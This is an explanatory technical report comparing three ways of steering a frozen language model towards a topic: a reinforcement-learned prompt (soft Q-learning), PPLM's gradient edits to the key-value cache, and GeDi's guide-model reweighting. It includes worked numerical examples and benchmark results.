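# Steering a frozen language model with a prompt learned by reinforcement learning, compared with PPLM and GeDi

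## What does it mean to steer a language model without changing its weights?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given an opening, the model continues it in a way that the training data make likely. Steering the model, also called controllable text generation, means giving the continuation a property chosen in advance, such as a topic, a tone or an absence of insults.

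One way to control what kind of text a model writes is to train it for that purpose. CTRL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters from 2019, learned from text labelled with one of over fifty "control codes", and a user picks a code to get the matching kind of text. The results are good, but *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) points out that the developers have to fix the codes beforehand and then train a very large model. The alternative is to leave an existing model's weights unchanged, or "frozen", and steer it from outside. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) favours freezing because large models are expensive to share and run, and one copy of a frozen model can serve many purposes. Steering a frozen model usually still requires training something smaller, whether a prompt, a classifier or a second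 language model.

*Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of getting a frozen model to write about a given topic. In the paper's own method, a small network is trained by reinforcement learning to generate a short prompt that goes before the input. The other two methods, PPLM (the Plug and Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues) and GeDi ("generative discriminator"; Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), intervene at every step of the writing. The running example in this report is a request from that experiment to write about space after the words "In summary".

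### From tokens to text

A language model works on tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually has a token of its own, and a rare word breaks up into several. GPT-2, the model family behind all three methods' original experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors that the layers compute on the way are the hidden states. At the end comes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

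P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only three tokens could follow "In summary,": "the" with a logit of 2, "we" with 1 and "NASA" with −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which gives probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Adding 2 to the logit of "NASA" raises its probability to 21%. The other two probabilities fall, but "the" remains 2.7 times as likely as "we".

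The software produces text by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again. Most systems first exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling, for example, draws only from the k most probable tokens; Guo and colleagues used k = 50 and Dathathri and colleagues used k = 10. Each drawn token becomes part of the context for later ones, so a single early "NASA" makes "launch" and "orbit" more likely from then on. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

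A transformer, the type of network that all these models use, can generate each new token without reprocessing the entire text. In each layer, every token gets a key and a value, both vectors. A new token also gets a third vector, a query. The match between this query and each earlier key determines how much of the corresponding value goes into the new token's hidden state. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe this store, the key-value cache, and note that it can also be computed once and reused for many inputs that share the same opening. A fixed prompt in front of the input therefore adds little computation.

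The cache can also be used to steer the model. Dathathri and colleagues call it H and describe generation as a loop in which the model takes the latest token and H, then returns the next logits and an updated H. Text before the latest token can influence what comes next only through H, so altering H has the same kind of effect as changing that text, even though the text itself stays the same.

### The target: p(x|a)

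An unsteered language model supplies p(x), the probability of a text x. Steering aims at p(x|a), the probability of x given that the text has attribute a, here "is about space". Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula leaves out a division by p(a), which is the same for every x and so does not affect how texts rank. The frozen model already provides p(x), which measures how plausible x is as language. An attribute model, which may be a trained classifier or a simple word list, provides p(a|x), which measures how likely it is that a given text is about space. "In summary, the committee approved the budget" has a high p(x) and a low p(a|x), while "In summary orbit orbit rocket NASA orbit" has a low p(x) and a high p(a|x). A sensible sentence about a space mission has moderately high values for both, so its product is the highest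 of the three.

The same rule works one token at a time. Suppose that, for the three tokens from before, an attribute model estimates the probability that the text will be about space as 0.9 if the next token is "NASA" and 0.1 if it is "the" or "we". Multiplying each token's original probability by its estimate and rescaling gives 55% for "the", 20% for "we" and 25% for "NASA". "NASA" is now seven times as likely as it was, but the next token is still usually a function word, as it should be in readable English.

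In principle, one can sample from p(x|a) by letting the frozen model write many continuations and keeping only those about space. This is slow when the topic rarely comes up. Across seven topics, human judges in Dathathri and colleagues' tests found only 11.1% of unsteered GPT-2 passages to be on the requested topic. Generating several passages and keeping the one with the best attribute score raised the share only to 15.8%. Practical methods therefore steer the generation itself, and they sample from p(x|a) only approximately. The attribute models are also rough. In PPLM's simplest version, p(a|x) is the total probability that the language model assigns to the words on a topic list, which is a crude measure of what a passage is about.

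Guo and colleagues balance much the same quantities, though they don't write their method as sampling from p(x|a). The logarithm of the product above is log p(x) + log p(a|x). Their reward similarly adds a topic score for the generated text to the log-likelihood of that text under a language model.

### Where a frozen model can be influenced

Steering a language model without changing its weights means changing its input, its hidden states or its output probabilities. A learned prompt adds material to the input before "In summary", and the model then runs as usual. PPLM changes the hidden states by shifting the cached keys and values at each step in the direction that raises the attribute model's score. GeDi reweights the output probabilities at each step, using a smaller language model to estimate how well each candidate token fits the topic.

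*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) groups methods in a similar way, placing PPLM among those that edit activations (another word for hidden states) and GeDi among those that act on logits. Its own method is about the simplest way to intervene on the output. It uses labelled texts to count which tokens appear unusually often in the wanted kind of writing. During generation, it takes the model's leading candidates and adds a constant to the logits of those that score highest on this measure, which is the same operation as adding 2 to the logit of "NASA".

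The categories in such a scheme can overlap. An and colleagues classify trained prompt vectors as a training method because the vectors must be trained, even though the language model stays frozen and the vectors enter through its input. When a method intervenes is also separate from where it intervenes. PPLM and GeDi are both decoding-time steering methods, which act at each step of generation. Like PPLM, Belitsky and colleagues edit the key-value cache, but they do so only once, after the model has processed the prompt and before it generates any text.

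### Discrete prompts, soft prompts and the word "soft"

One prompt that Guo and colleagues' generator produced for the topic of space was "legal space science and space". With this prompt in front of "In summary", the frozen model generated text about testing "the theory of space and other objects" and supporting NASA. Few people would have written that prompt by hand, but it is a discrete prompt because it consists of ordinary vocabulary tokens that anyone could type.

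A soft prompt, or continuous prompt, skips the vocabulary. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, give the definition in a compact form. If the input has n tokens with embeddings e₁, …, eₙ, each a vector of d numbers, then a soft prompt is a set of m further vectors of the same length, and the model receives

(p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ)

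Training changes only the m × d numbers in the p's. The smallest GPT-2 models have d = 768, so a soft prompt of five vectors has 3,840 trainable numbers. The vectors don't have to match the embedding of any real word, and the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) lists this freedom as one of the distinguishing features of continuous prompts.

Lester and colleagues learn soft prompts by backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which calculates how the error would change with each adjustable number and moves every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This does not work for a prompt made of tokens, because no token lies a small step from "space" towards "comet". Trying every prompt is also impractical, since GPT-2's vocabulary permits about 3 × 10²³ different strings of five tokens. Reinforcement learning is one way to search among them,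 because it needs only a score for each attempt.

The "soft" in soft Q-learning, the algorithm that Guo and colleagues chose for this search, refers to a way of taking a maximum and has nothing to do with prompt vectors. A Q-value estimates how much reward will follow from taking a certain action now. Ordinary Q-learning sets the value of a situation to the highest Q-value among the available actions. Soft Q-learning uses log Σ exp(Q) instead, so the other actions also contribute. With Q-values of 2, 1 and −1, the hard maximum is 2 and the soft one is 2.35. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), from which the method comes, includes a setting α that controls how strongly randomness is rewarded. As α goes to zero, the soft maximum becomes the hard one.

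The 2021 experiment that compared reinforcement-learned prompts with PPLM and GeDi used soft Q-learning to produce discrete prompts and did not test soft prompts. The two are easy to confuse, partly because reinforcement learning has also been used to train soft prompts. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) prepends trainable vectors to the input of a frozen model and trains them with rewards. The figures from the 2021 comparison don't directly measure how well that technique works.

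### A little reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well they turned out. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation, or state. A text generator's policy is a set of probabilities over the next token. When Guo and colleagues' prompt generator writes a prompt for the topic "space", the state is the topic plus the part of the prompt written so far, and an action is the next token. Every action but the last gets zero reward, because other models can score the output for topic and language quality only after the prompt is complete and the frozen model has used it to continue the text "In summary".

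The policy is the small prompt generator, which changes during training. The frozen model is part of the environment the generator acts in. By contrast, when chatbots are trained on human feedback with reinforcement learning, the language model itself is the policy and its weights change.

Training data are on-policy if the current version of the agent produced them, as defined in the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. For the prompt generator, on-policy data are prompts it has just written. Its off-policy data were noisy texts that Guo and colleagues built from topic names, keywords and the output of a paraphrasing model. An untrained generator writes mostly gibberish, which gets no reward to learn from, while training only on off-policy data depends heavily on the quality of those texts.

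### Topic accuracy and perplexity

Topic accuracy is the degree to which a judge finds the generated text to be on the requested topic. Guo and colleagues used a zero-shot classifier as the judge, a model that can score a text against a label such as "space" without having trained on examples of that label. Dathathri and colleagues used human judges, so the two experiments' percentages are not directly comparable.

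Perplexity stands in for fluency. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model that does the scoring. For a text of N tokens, it is one divided by the probability of the text, with the Nth root taken to cancel out the effect of length:

perplexity = p(x₁, …, x_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a scoring model gives the four tokens of "the rocket reached orbit" probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, given the tokens before each one. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Replacing only "orbit" with "parsley", which has a probability of 1/1024, lowers the product to 1/65,536 and raises the perplexity to 16.

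Developers normally use perplexity to compare models on the same text, where a lower figure means a better predictor (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Research on steering instead uses one fixed model to score different texts. A lower figure then means only that the text is more predictable, and predictable text can be bad. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a toy language of three colour words in which "red" has a probability of 0.8 and "blue" 0.1. The sequence "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89. Five reds in a row would have a lower perplexity, 1.25, even though the sequence is duller to read.

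Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned perplexity as a measure of open-ended writing, and they also had people rate fluency from 1 to 5. Perplexity also depends on the model used to calculate it. Dathathri and colleagues used the original GPT, while Guo and colleagues used a distilled GPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, so a perplexity of 30 may not mean the same thing in both experiments.

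## How do PPLM and GeDi steer a model while it writes?

PPLM and GeDi both apply the product p(x) · p(a|x) at every token. PPLM follows gradients through the frozen model's layers, so it needs full access to the model's internals. GeDi needs only the frozen model's output probabilities and a second language model with the same vocabulary.

### One PPLM step

For example, when PPLM writes a text about space that starts with "In summary", the frozen model first processes these two tokens and stores their keys and values in the cache H. Dathathri and colleagues used the GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, which has 24 layers. Each layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token, so the cache contains 49,152 numbers per token. PPLM adjusts only these numbers.

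The step begins with an ordinary forward pass, which gives the unsteered distribution p for the next token. The attribute model, here a word list, then scores the situation. The list for space has 18 entries, from "planet", "orbit" and "star" to "starship" and "meteor". The score is

log p(a|x) = log Σᵢ p(wᵢ)

where p(wᵢ) is the probability of the list word wᵢ as the next token. If the 18 words together have a probability of 0.2%, the score is −6.2. If they have 2%, it is −3.9. The list contains no trainable parameters, so anyone can define a new topic by typing out some words.

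Next comes a backward pass. PPLM holds the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to calculate how the score changes with each number in the cache. Write ΔH for the total adjustment to the cache, which starts at zero, and g for the gradient, the list of directions in which the score rises fastest:

g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

The step size α controls the steering strength, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, calculated separately for each layer. Dividing by it stops a steep gradient from causing a huge update. With γ = 1, every update would have length α. For most topics, Dathathri and colleagues set α to 0.01 and γ to 1.5.

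One update changes the score only a little, so PPLM repeats the scoring, the backward pass and the update 3 to 10 times for each token. The topic experiments used 3 repetitions. A last forward pass with the shifted cache H + ΔH then gives a steered distribution, p̃. The words "In summary" have not changed, but their keys and values are now slightly more like those of a text about space. Dathathri and colleagues call this effect "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

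When PPLM steers with a word list, it adjusts only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent passages than adjusting the whole cache and takes less computation. A passage about space needs a word like "orbit" only now and then, so PPLM also normalises the gradient by the largest gradient length so far instead of the current one. This makes the updates smaller at positions where a list word is unlikely to fit.

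PPLM carries the shifted cache over to the next token and repeats the whole procedure. *GradCuit* (2026), which refines a model's hidden reasoning states in a similar way, classes PPLM as a test-time optimisation method, meaning one that uses extra computation on each output instead of on training. Later work has tried to avoid repeating the procedure at each token. Belitsky and colleagues report that their single edit of the cache causes less delay than continuous intervention and is less sensitive to the choice of settings.

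### Keeping PPLM's text readable

The quickest way to raise a word-list score is to make a list word the next token every time. Without limits, PPLM's updates would lead towards text like "orbit orbit orbit", which scores very well but makes no sense. PPLM limits the updates in two ways, both of which use the unsteered distribution p as the standard for plausible English.

The first restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

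KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σᵥ p̃(v) · log( p̃(v) / p(v) )

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions are identical. PPLM subtracts λ times this sum from the attribute score before calculating the gradient, so each update is a compromise between moving towards the topic and staying close to the original model. Dathathri and colleagues found that λ = 0.01 works well across tasks.

This penalty is light. Suppose "orbit" replaces "NASA" in the earlier three-token vocabulary, and the frozen model gives "the" 71%, "we" 26% and "orbit" 3.5%. If the updates change these figures to 35%, 15% and 50%, the KL divergence is about 1.0 and the penalty 0.01, while the log-probability of "orbit" rises by 2.7.

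The other restraint, geometric-mean fusion, acts after the updates. PPLM doesn't draw the next token from p̃ directly. It draws from a weighted blend with the original distribution:

p_final(v) = (1/β) · p̃(v)^κ · p(v)^(1−κ)

Here β rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and κ is the weight of the steered distribution. The next token is drawn from the steered distribution alone at κ = 1 and from the original alone at κ = 0. Values between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well, and the setting for the topic of space was 0.9. In the example, fusion at 0.9 lowers the steered probability of "orbit" from 50% to 42%. The reduction is larger for tokens to which the frozen model gives a very low probability. If the original probability of "orbit" had been one in a million, fusion would have lowered the steered probability from 50% to about 20%.

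The penalty shapes ΔH and so affects later tokens through the cache, while fusion changes only how the current token is sampled. Both are mild at the published settings, so the small step size and few updates also help keep the text fluent. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (2021) applied PPLM to a different task and found that raising α and κ strengthened control but could also make the text ungrammatical or degenerate.

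PPLM's penalty on drift has stayed in use longer than the rest of its method. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, steer a frozen model by adding optimised vectors to the hidden states just before the logits. Their penalty approximates the effect of the KL divergence over a whole generated sequence, and the approximation is good as long as the added vectors are small. On four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, their method reached the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

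The attribute model can also score several finished passages and rank them. Before ranking, the software discards repetitive passages, which are those with too small a share of distinct single words, word pairs and word triples. For the topic experiments, Dathathri and colleagues generated batches of ten and kept the three highest-scoring passages. This ranking is optional and needs no gradients, so it also works on unsteered text.

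### A classifier in place of the word list

For attributes that a short list of words can't capture, such as positive sentiment, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier. It takes the average of the frozen model's hidden states as input and outputs a probability for each class. The classifier has about a thousand trainable parameters per attribute, so training it takes little compute.

The classifier makes the backward pass harder because it can score the next token only after the frozen model has processed it. Gradients can't pass through sampling, since a small change in the cache either leaves the sampled token the same or switches it to a different one. During the updates, PPLM therefore feeds the model an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a sampled token. The classifier then scores the resulting hidden state. The average doesn't correspond to any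 real token, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it gives a biased estimate. They preferred it because the alternatives, including the reinforcement-learning estimator REINFORCE, would have converged more slowly.

In a test of positive and negative sentiment, human judges found the wanted sentiment in 19.3% of unsteered passages and 39.6% of passages written with PPLM's updates. Sentiment control depended heavily on also ranking the samples and selecting among them, which raised the share to 73.7%. The updates alone lowered rated fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 on the five-point scale, and ranking brought it back up to 3.29.

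### PPLM's own topic test

Dathathri and colleagues tested topic control by comparing four variants on seven word lists: science, military, legal, computers, space, politics and religion. Each variant continued 20 openings, such as "In summary", three times per topic, for 420 passages per variant. Three people judged each pair of passages without knowing which variant had written them. They chose the passage that fitted the topic better, "both" or "neither", and the majority choice counted.

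| Variant | On topic (human judges) | Perplexity | Fluency, 1–5 (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 39.85 | 3.60 |
| Unsteered GPT-2 with ranking | 15.8% | 38.39 | 3.68 |
| PPLM updates | 46.9% | 43.62 | 3.39 |
| PPLM updates with ranking | 51.7% | 44.04 | 3.52 |

Updating the cache accounts for most of the gain, adding 35.8 percentage points, while ranking adds another 4.8. On average, the full method reduces text quality only slightly, raising perplexity by about four points and lowering fluency by about a tenth of a point. Nearly half of its passages were still off topic.

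Results vary a lot between topics. With ranking, politics reached 69.4% and military only 27.2%. Space rose from 7.2% to 45.0%, but its perplexity rose from 34.38 to 44.71 and its fluency fell from 3.63 to 3.30, both larger declines in quality than average. For the updates without ranking, the paper's breakdown by topic lists 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers. Those two figures are probably misprints, because with them the seven topics would average 34%, not the reported 46.9%.

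In these passages, raising the probability of the words on a topic's list also raised the probability of related words. In one science passage, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first list word, "laws". "NASA" is not on the space list, but shifting the hidden states towards planets and spacecraft can still make it more likely. However, a list doesn't distinguish between the meanings of a word. When Dathathri and colleagues combined the opening "The pizza" with the topic of space, the model produced a passage about a restaurant with plenty of seating space and an "outdoor space space". The opening "The chicken" led to a passage about the growth of starfish, described as "the stars that inhabit the inner solar system".

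The test compared PPLM with CTRL and weighted decoding. CTRL covered five of the seven topics, and judges found 50.0% of its passages on topic, against 56.0% of PPLM's, though CTRL's text had a much lower perplexity of 24.48. Weighted decoding, which multiplies the probability of every list word by 11 and then draws from the top five tokens, reached 35.7%, against 47.8% for PPLM. PPLM's share on the same seven topics varied between 47.8% and 51.7% depending on what the judges saw beside it, so differences of a few points mean little.

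Dathathri and colleagues conclude from their weighted decoding result that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting the output. The experiment supports this for one crude form of reweighting, which boosts "orbit" but not "NASA". GeDi also reweights the output, but it has an estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

### GeDi: a language model used as a classifier

GeDi takes its estimates from a class-conditional language model, which is trained on texts that each begin with a class label. It learns how likely each next token is in texts of a given class. CTRL, another model of this kind, generates the finished text itself, but Krause and colleagues use a small one only to guide the frozen model, which generates the text.

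A model that predicts text under different labels can also classify text using Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues give the example "It was amazing, I loved it!" The model's average loss per token is 2.4 after the label "positive" and 2.9 after "negative". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the sentence is more likely under "positive". If both labels are equally common beforehand, "positive" is therefore the more probable label for the sentence.

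How much more probable depends on how the calculation treats length. The sentence has eight tokens, so the total gap in log-probability is 8 × 0.5 = 4, which makes the class "positive" with a probability of 98%. A review of 40 tokens with the same average gap would come out above 99.9999%, although each of its words is no more telling. Such overconfidence would make the guide useless after a few sentences, because no new token could change its verdict. GeDi therefore takes a root that grows with the length t of the text. With equal prior probabilities for the class c and its opposite c̄, the formula is

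P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(s/t) / [ P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(s/t) + P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)^(s/t) ]

The scale s is a single number learned in training. With s = 1, both the short sentence and the long review come out at 62%.

For topics, the label for c is "true" followed by the topic, and the label for c̄ is "false" followed by the topic, so the running example would use "true space" and "false space". Krause and colleagues call these labels the control code and the anti-control code. They turn a choice among many topics into a yes-or-no question about one, so the guide needs only two passes per token, however many topics it was trained on.

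The two passes are enough to classify every possible one-token continuation. The first takes the control code and the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the second does the same with the anti-control code. For each candidate token, GeDi combines the two probabilities with the running totals for the earlier text and applies the formula above. An ordinary classifier would have to process each extended text separately, which would take tens of thousands of passes to generate one token.

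Comparing the codes also removes biases that the guide learned from its training data. Krause and colleagues trained one guide on film reviews to recognise positive and negative sentiment. When this guide continued the opening of a book scene by itself with the positive code, the text turned into a film review. A word like "cinematic" is common in both positive and negative reviews, so its probability is high under both codes, the ratio is close to 1, and GeDi gives it no advantage. When GeDi used this ratio to guide GPT-2, the model continued the same opening as a scene with a warm tone, and human judges rated such continuations as book-like as those of unguided GPT-2.

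### One GeDi step with numbers

GeDi multiplies the frozen model's probability for each candidate token v by the class probability, raised to a power ω:

P_w(v) ∝ P_LM(v) · P(c | x₁…xₜ₋₁, v)^ω

With ω = 1, this is the token-by-token version of Bayes' rule from the previous section. Suppose the frozen model is about to write the first token after an opening, and assigns probabilities of 0.05 to "rocket", 0.60 to "the" and 0.35 to "goal". The guide assigns each of these tokens a probability under "space" and a probability under "not space", and spreads the remainder over other tokens. The priors are equal and s is 1.

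| | "rocket" | "the" | "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Guide under "space" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Guide under "not space" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Class probability | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Result with ω = 1 | 11% | 74% | 14% |
| Result with ω = 10 | 97% | 3% | below 0.001% |

For "rocket", the class probability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 0.91. Multiplying this by the frozen model's probability of 0.05 gives 0.045. The products for "the" and "goal" are 0.30 and 0.058, and dividing each product by their sum of 0.404 gives the percentages in the table. "Rocket" rises from 5% to 11%, and "goal" drops from 35% to 14%.

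With ω = 1, GeDi can favour a token over a neutral one by a factor of at most 2, because a neutral token like "the" has a class probability of 0.5 and no token can exceed 1. The exponent raises that limit to 2^ω, which is 1,024 at ω = 10, and this is why "rocket" jumps to 97%. Setting ω above 1 deliberately departs from the target p(x) · p(a|x) and gives the topic more weight than Bayes' rule would. GeDi adds ω · log P(c | x₁…xₜ₋₁, v) to the logit of each token v. This addition depends on the token and on everything before it, whereas An and colleagues add the same constant to the logit of every favoured token.

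Krause and colleagues set ω to 30. At the first position, this would leave "the" with a chance of about one in five million, and the output could hardly be English. Length normalisation makes such a high exponent usable. If the same three candidates come at the twentieth position of a text whose first 19 tokens fit both classes equally well, the evidence from the new token counts for only a twentieth as much, and the class probabilities become 0.529, 0.500 and 0.480. Raised to the power of 30, they give "rocket" a 28% chance, "the" 62% and "goal" 11%. The same setting therefore steers hard at the start of a text and more gently later, which suits topics, since an early "rocket" influences everything after it.

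### The filter

After the reweighting, GeDi removes some tokens. It ranks all candidates by class probability and keeps tokens from the top until their reweighted probabilities add up to at least ρ. It also keeps every token whose class probability is above a threshold τ, on the grounds that a token that clearly fits the topic needs no filtering. GeDi sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. Krause and colleagues used ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8 in their experiments.

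In the example with ω = 1, "rocket" ranks first but has only 11% of the probability, so the filter also keeps "the". It removes "goal", leaving "rocket" with 13% and "the" with 87%. With ω = 10, "rocket" passes the 20% mark alone, so the filter removes every other token. At the twentieth position, "rocket" also passes the mark alone, and the filter raises its probability from 28% to 100%. The filter is less drastic with a full vocabulary, because many more tokens share the upper ranks. Still, it can steer more strongly than the exponent, and someone who tunes only ω may misjudge how strongly the system is steering.

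Krause and colleagues describe the exponent and the filter as heuristics that worked well in practice, and note that many others are possible once each candidate has a class probability. The published samples use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Under greedy decoding, the first position of the example is "the" when the exponent ω is 1 and "rocket" when it is 10.

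### Training the guide

The quality of GeDi's steering depends on the ratio between two predictions, and ordinary training pays no attention to that ratio. A class-conditional model normally learns by predicting the next word after the correct label. Most words are about equally likely under either label, so the model can become a good predictor while barely using the label. Krause and colleagues therefore add a second objective:

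L = μ · L_g + (1 − μ) · L_d

L_g is the usual generative loss, the average of −log P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, c) over the tokens of the training texts. L_d is a discriminative loss, the average of −log P(c | x) over whole texts, where P(c | x) comes from the length-normalised formula. It falls when the model assigns a text to the right class. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, balances the two losses. L_d makes the guide a considerably better classifier, and L_g keeps its word predictions sensible, which matters because GeDi uses them at every step.

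For topics, half of the training examples pair a text with its real topic and the label "true", and the other half pair a text with a wrong topic and the label "false". An article about a football match might appear once as "true sports" and once as "false business". The guide has 345 million parameters, as many as the model that PPLM steered in its tests, and training it takes several hours on one graphics processor. PPLM's word lists need no training and its classifiers need very little, but PPLM needs more computation than GeDi for each token.

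### GeDi's own tests

Krause and colleagues trained a topic guide on AG News, a collection of news articles about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. They used it to steer GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is more than four times as large as the guide. Human judges rated the relevance and linguistic quality of the output for each topic. Krause and colleagues reported that the guide controlled the topic very well and that quality remained high. This evidence is narrower than PPLM's topic test because the guide was trained on thousands of labelled articles about the same four topics it was tested on.

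Space is not one of the four topics, so steering towards it requires what Krause and colleagues call zero-shot control: putting a new word after "true" and "false" and hoping that the guide generalises. In their published example, the word was "climate", and GPT2-XL continued an opening about a finding that worried scientists by writing about ocean acidification. This probably works because the guide started as a pretrained GPT-2. Its embedding for "climate" was already close to those of related words, and training on news taught it to check whether a text matches the word after "true". Krause and colleagues tested this only with single-token topic words. "Space" is a single token, but the tests don't show how the method handles a topic such as "quantum computing", which is more than one token.

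GeDi steers away from a property by swapping the two codes. Judges rated continuations of 100 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. With a guide trained on toxic comments, average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3. Linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 4, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Stronger control did not make the text worse in this case, perhaps because much toxic text is badly written.

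Other groups report less favourable results. An and colleagues used GeDi to control the difficulty and politeness of text from two Llama 3 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. On the model with 8 billion parameters, GeDi produced the requested one of three reading levels in 39% of cases, barely above chance. For politeness, its success rate was 22%, compared with 57% for an ordinary prompt, and its perplexity was 52, compared with 19 for the prompt. These tests covered style rather than topic, and the paper proposes a competing method. Still, the results suggest that GeDi's settings and guides don't carry over to new models and attributes without further work.

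Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested twelve systems, including PPLM and GeDi, in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. They had no system of their own to promote, and they used shared datasets and several classifiers for each attribute instead of one. The results differed substantially from those in the original papers and were mostly worse.

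## How does reinforcement learning find a prompt that steers the model?

Guo and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find a short prompt for each topic before generation begins. The frozen model then continues the prompt and "In summary" as it would any other text, whereas PPLM and GeDi steer the model at every token. They released the method in June 2021 and published it in a conference volume in December 2022.

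### From a topic to a reward

The prompt generator is a small transformer with three layers, four attention heads and hidden states of 64 numbers. It takes a topic, such as "space", and writes a prompt of at most 5, 10 or 15 tokens, depending on the experiment. The software puts this prompt in front of one of 20 openings, such as "In summary" or "This essay discusses". A frozen distilled GPT-2 with 82 million parameters then continues the text.

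Two more models score the result. The topic score comes from a zero-shot classifier with 407 million parameters, which originally learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a classifier can estimate how likely it is that a statement like "This text is about space" follows from the passage. The language score is the log-likelihood of the continuation under a distilled GPT-2. For a prompt z and its continuations y, the reward is

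R(z) = average over y of [ topic score(y) + log p(y) ]

Both scores have a weight of 1. During training, the frozen model writes two continuations for each prompt, because chance, as well as the prompt, affects whether a continuation is on topic. Averaging over the two removes some of this noise, but much of it remains.

The reward depends only on the continuation, not on whether the prompt is grammatical, so the generator can produce prompts such as "legal space science and space". The generator receives the topic but not the opening, so each prompt has to work with all 20 openings. After training, the generator produces one prompt for each of the seven topics using beam search, which keeps several promising partial prompts at each step and returns the most probable complete one. Once these seven prompts are saved, the generator is no longer needed.

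### Why backpropagation stops at sampled text

Training the generator by backpropagation alone would require calculating how the reward changes when one of the generator's weights changes slightly. That calculation fails both when the generator samples the prompt and when the frozen model samples the continuation, because gradients can't pass through sampling.

PPLM gets around a similar obstacle by feeding the model a weighted average of token embeddings, but its classifier scores text only one token ahead, while the classifier here has to score a whole passage. Lester and colleagues don't face the problem because their training examples include the correct output, so the prompt only has to make the frozen model give that output a high probability. Training a soft prompt on the topic reward would avoid sampling the prompt, but the frozen model would still sample the continuation.

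Reinforcement learning treats everything between the finished prompt and the reward as a black box. It doesn't need gradients through the frozen model or the classifier, so the frozen model and the two scoring models could run on someone else's computer, as long as the reward comes back as a number.

### Why the usual algorithms struggle

This search is hard because the only reward arrives after the last token, and each position in the prompt could hold any of tens of thousands of tokens.

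Policy gradient, the most common approach in text generation, samples a prompt and changes the generator's weights θ according to

Δθ ∝ R(z) · ∇ log π(z)

where π(z) is the probability that the generator gives to the whole prompt. The higher the reward, the more the update raises that probability. The gibberish from an untrained generator, however, all scores about equally badly, so the updates carry little information. Policy gradient also normally needs new on-policy samples for every update, and here every new sample means two more passages to generate and score.

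Guo and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty on a different task, in which a model turns a list of facts about a restaurant into a description. They measured the overlap with human-written descriptions using BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100. Policy gradient from scratch scored 0, while soft Q-learning from scratch scored 41.70, about the same as ordinary training on the human descriptions (41.75). Policy gradient scored 42.26 when the model had first learned to imitate those descriptions. Guo and colleagues also gave policy gradient this kind of head start in the prompt experiments, so they compared soft Q-learning with a version of policy gradient that could learn.

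Ordinary Q-learning can use off-policy data, including text from people or other programs. It trains a network to predict the Q-value of each action by reducing the loss

½ · ( r_t + max_a Q̄(s_{t+1}, a) − Q(s_t, a_t) )²

Here s_t is the prompt so far (plus the topic), a_t is the next token and r_t is the immediate reward. Q̄ is the target network, a slowly changing copy of the network that gives the predictions a steadier target. For the first four tokens of a five-token prompt, r_t is zero, so the network learns only from its own estimate of future reward, a method called bootstrapping.

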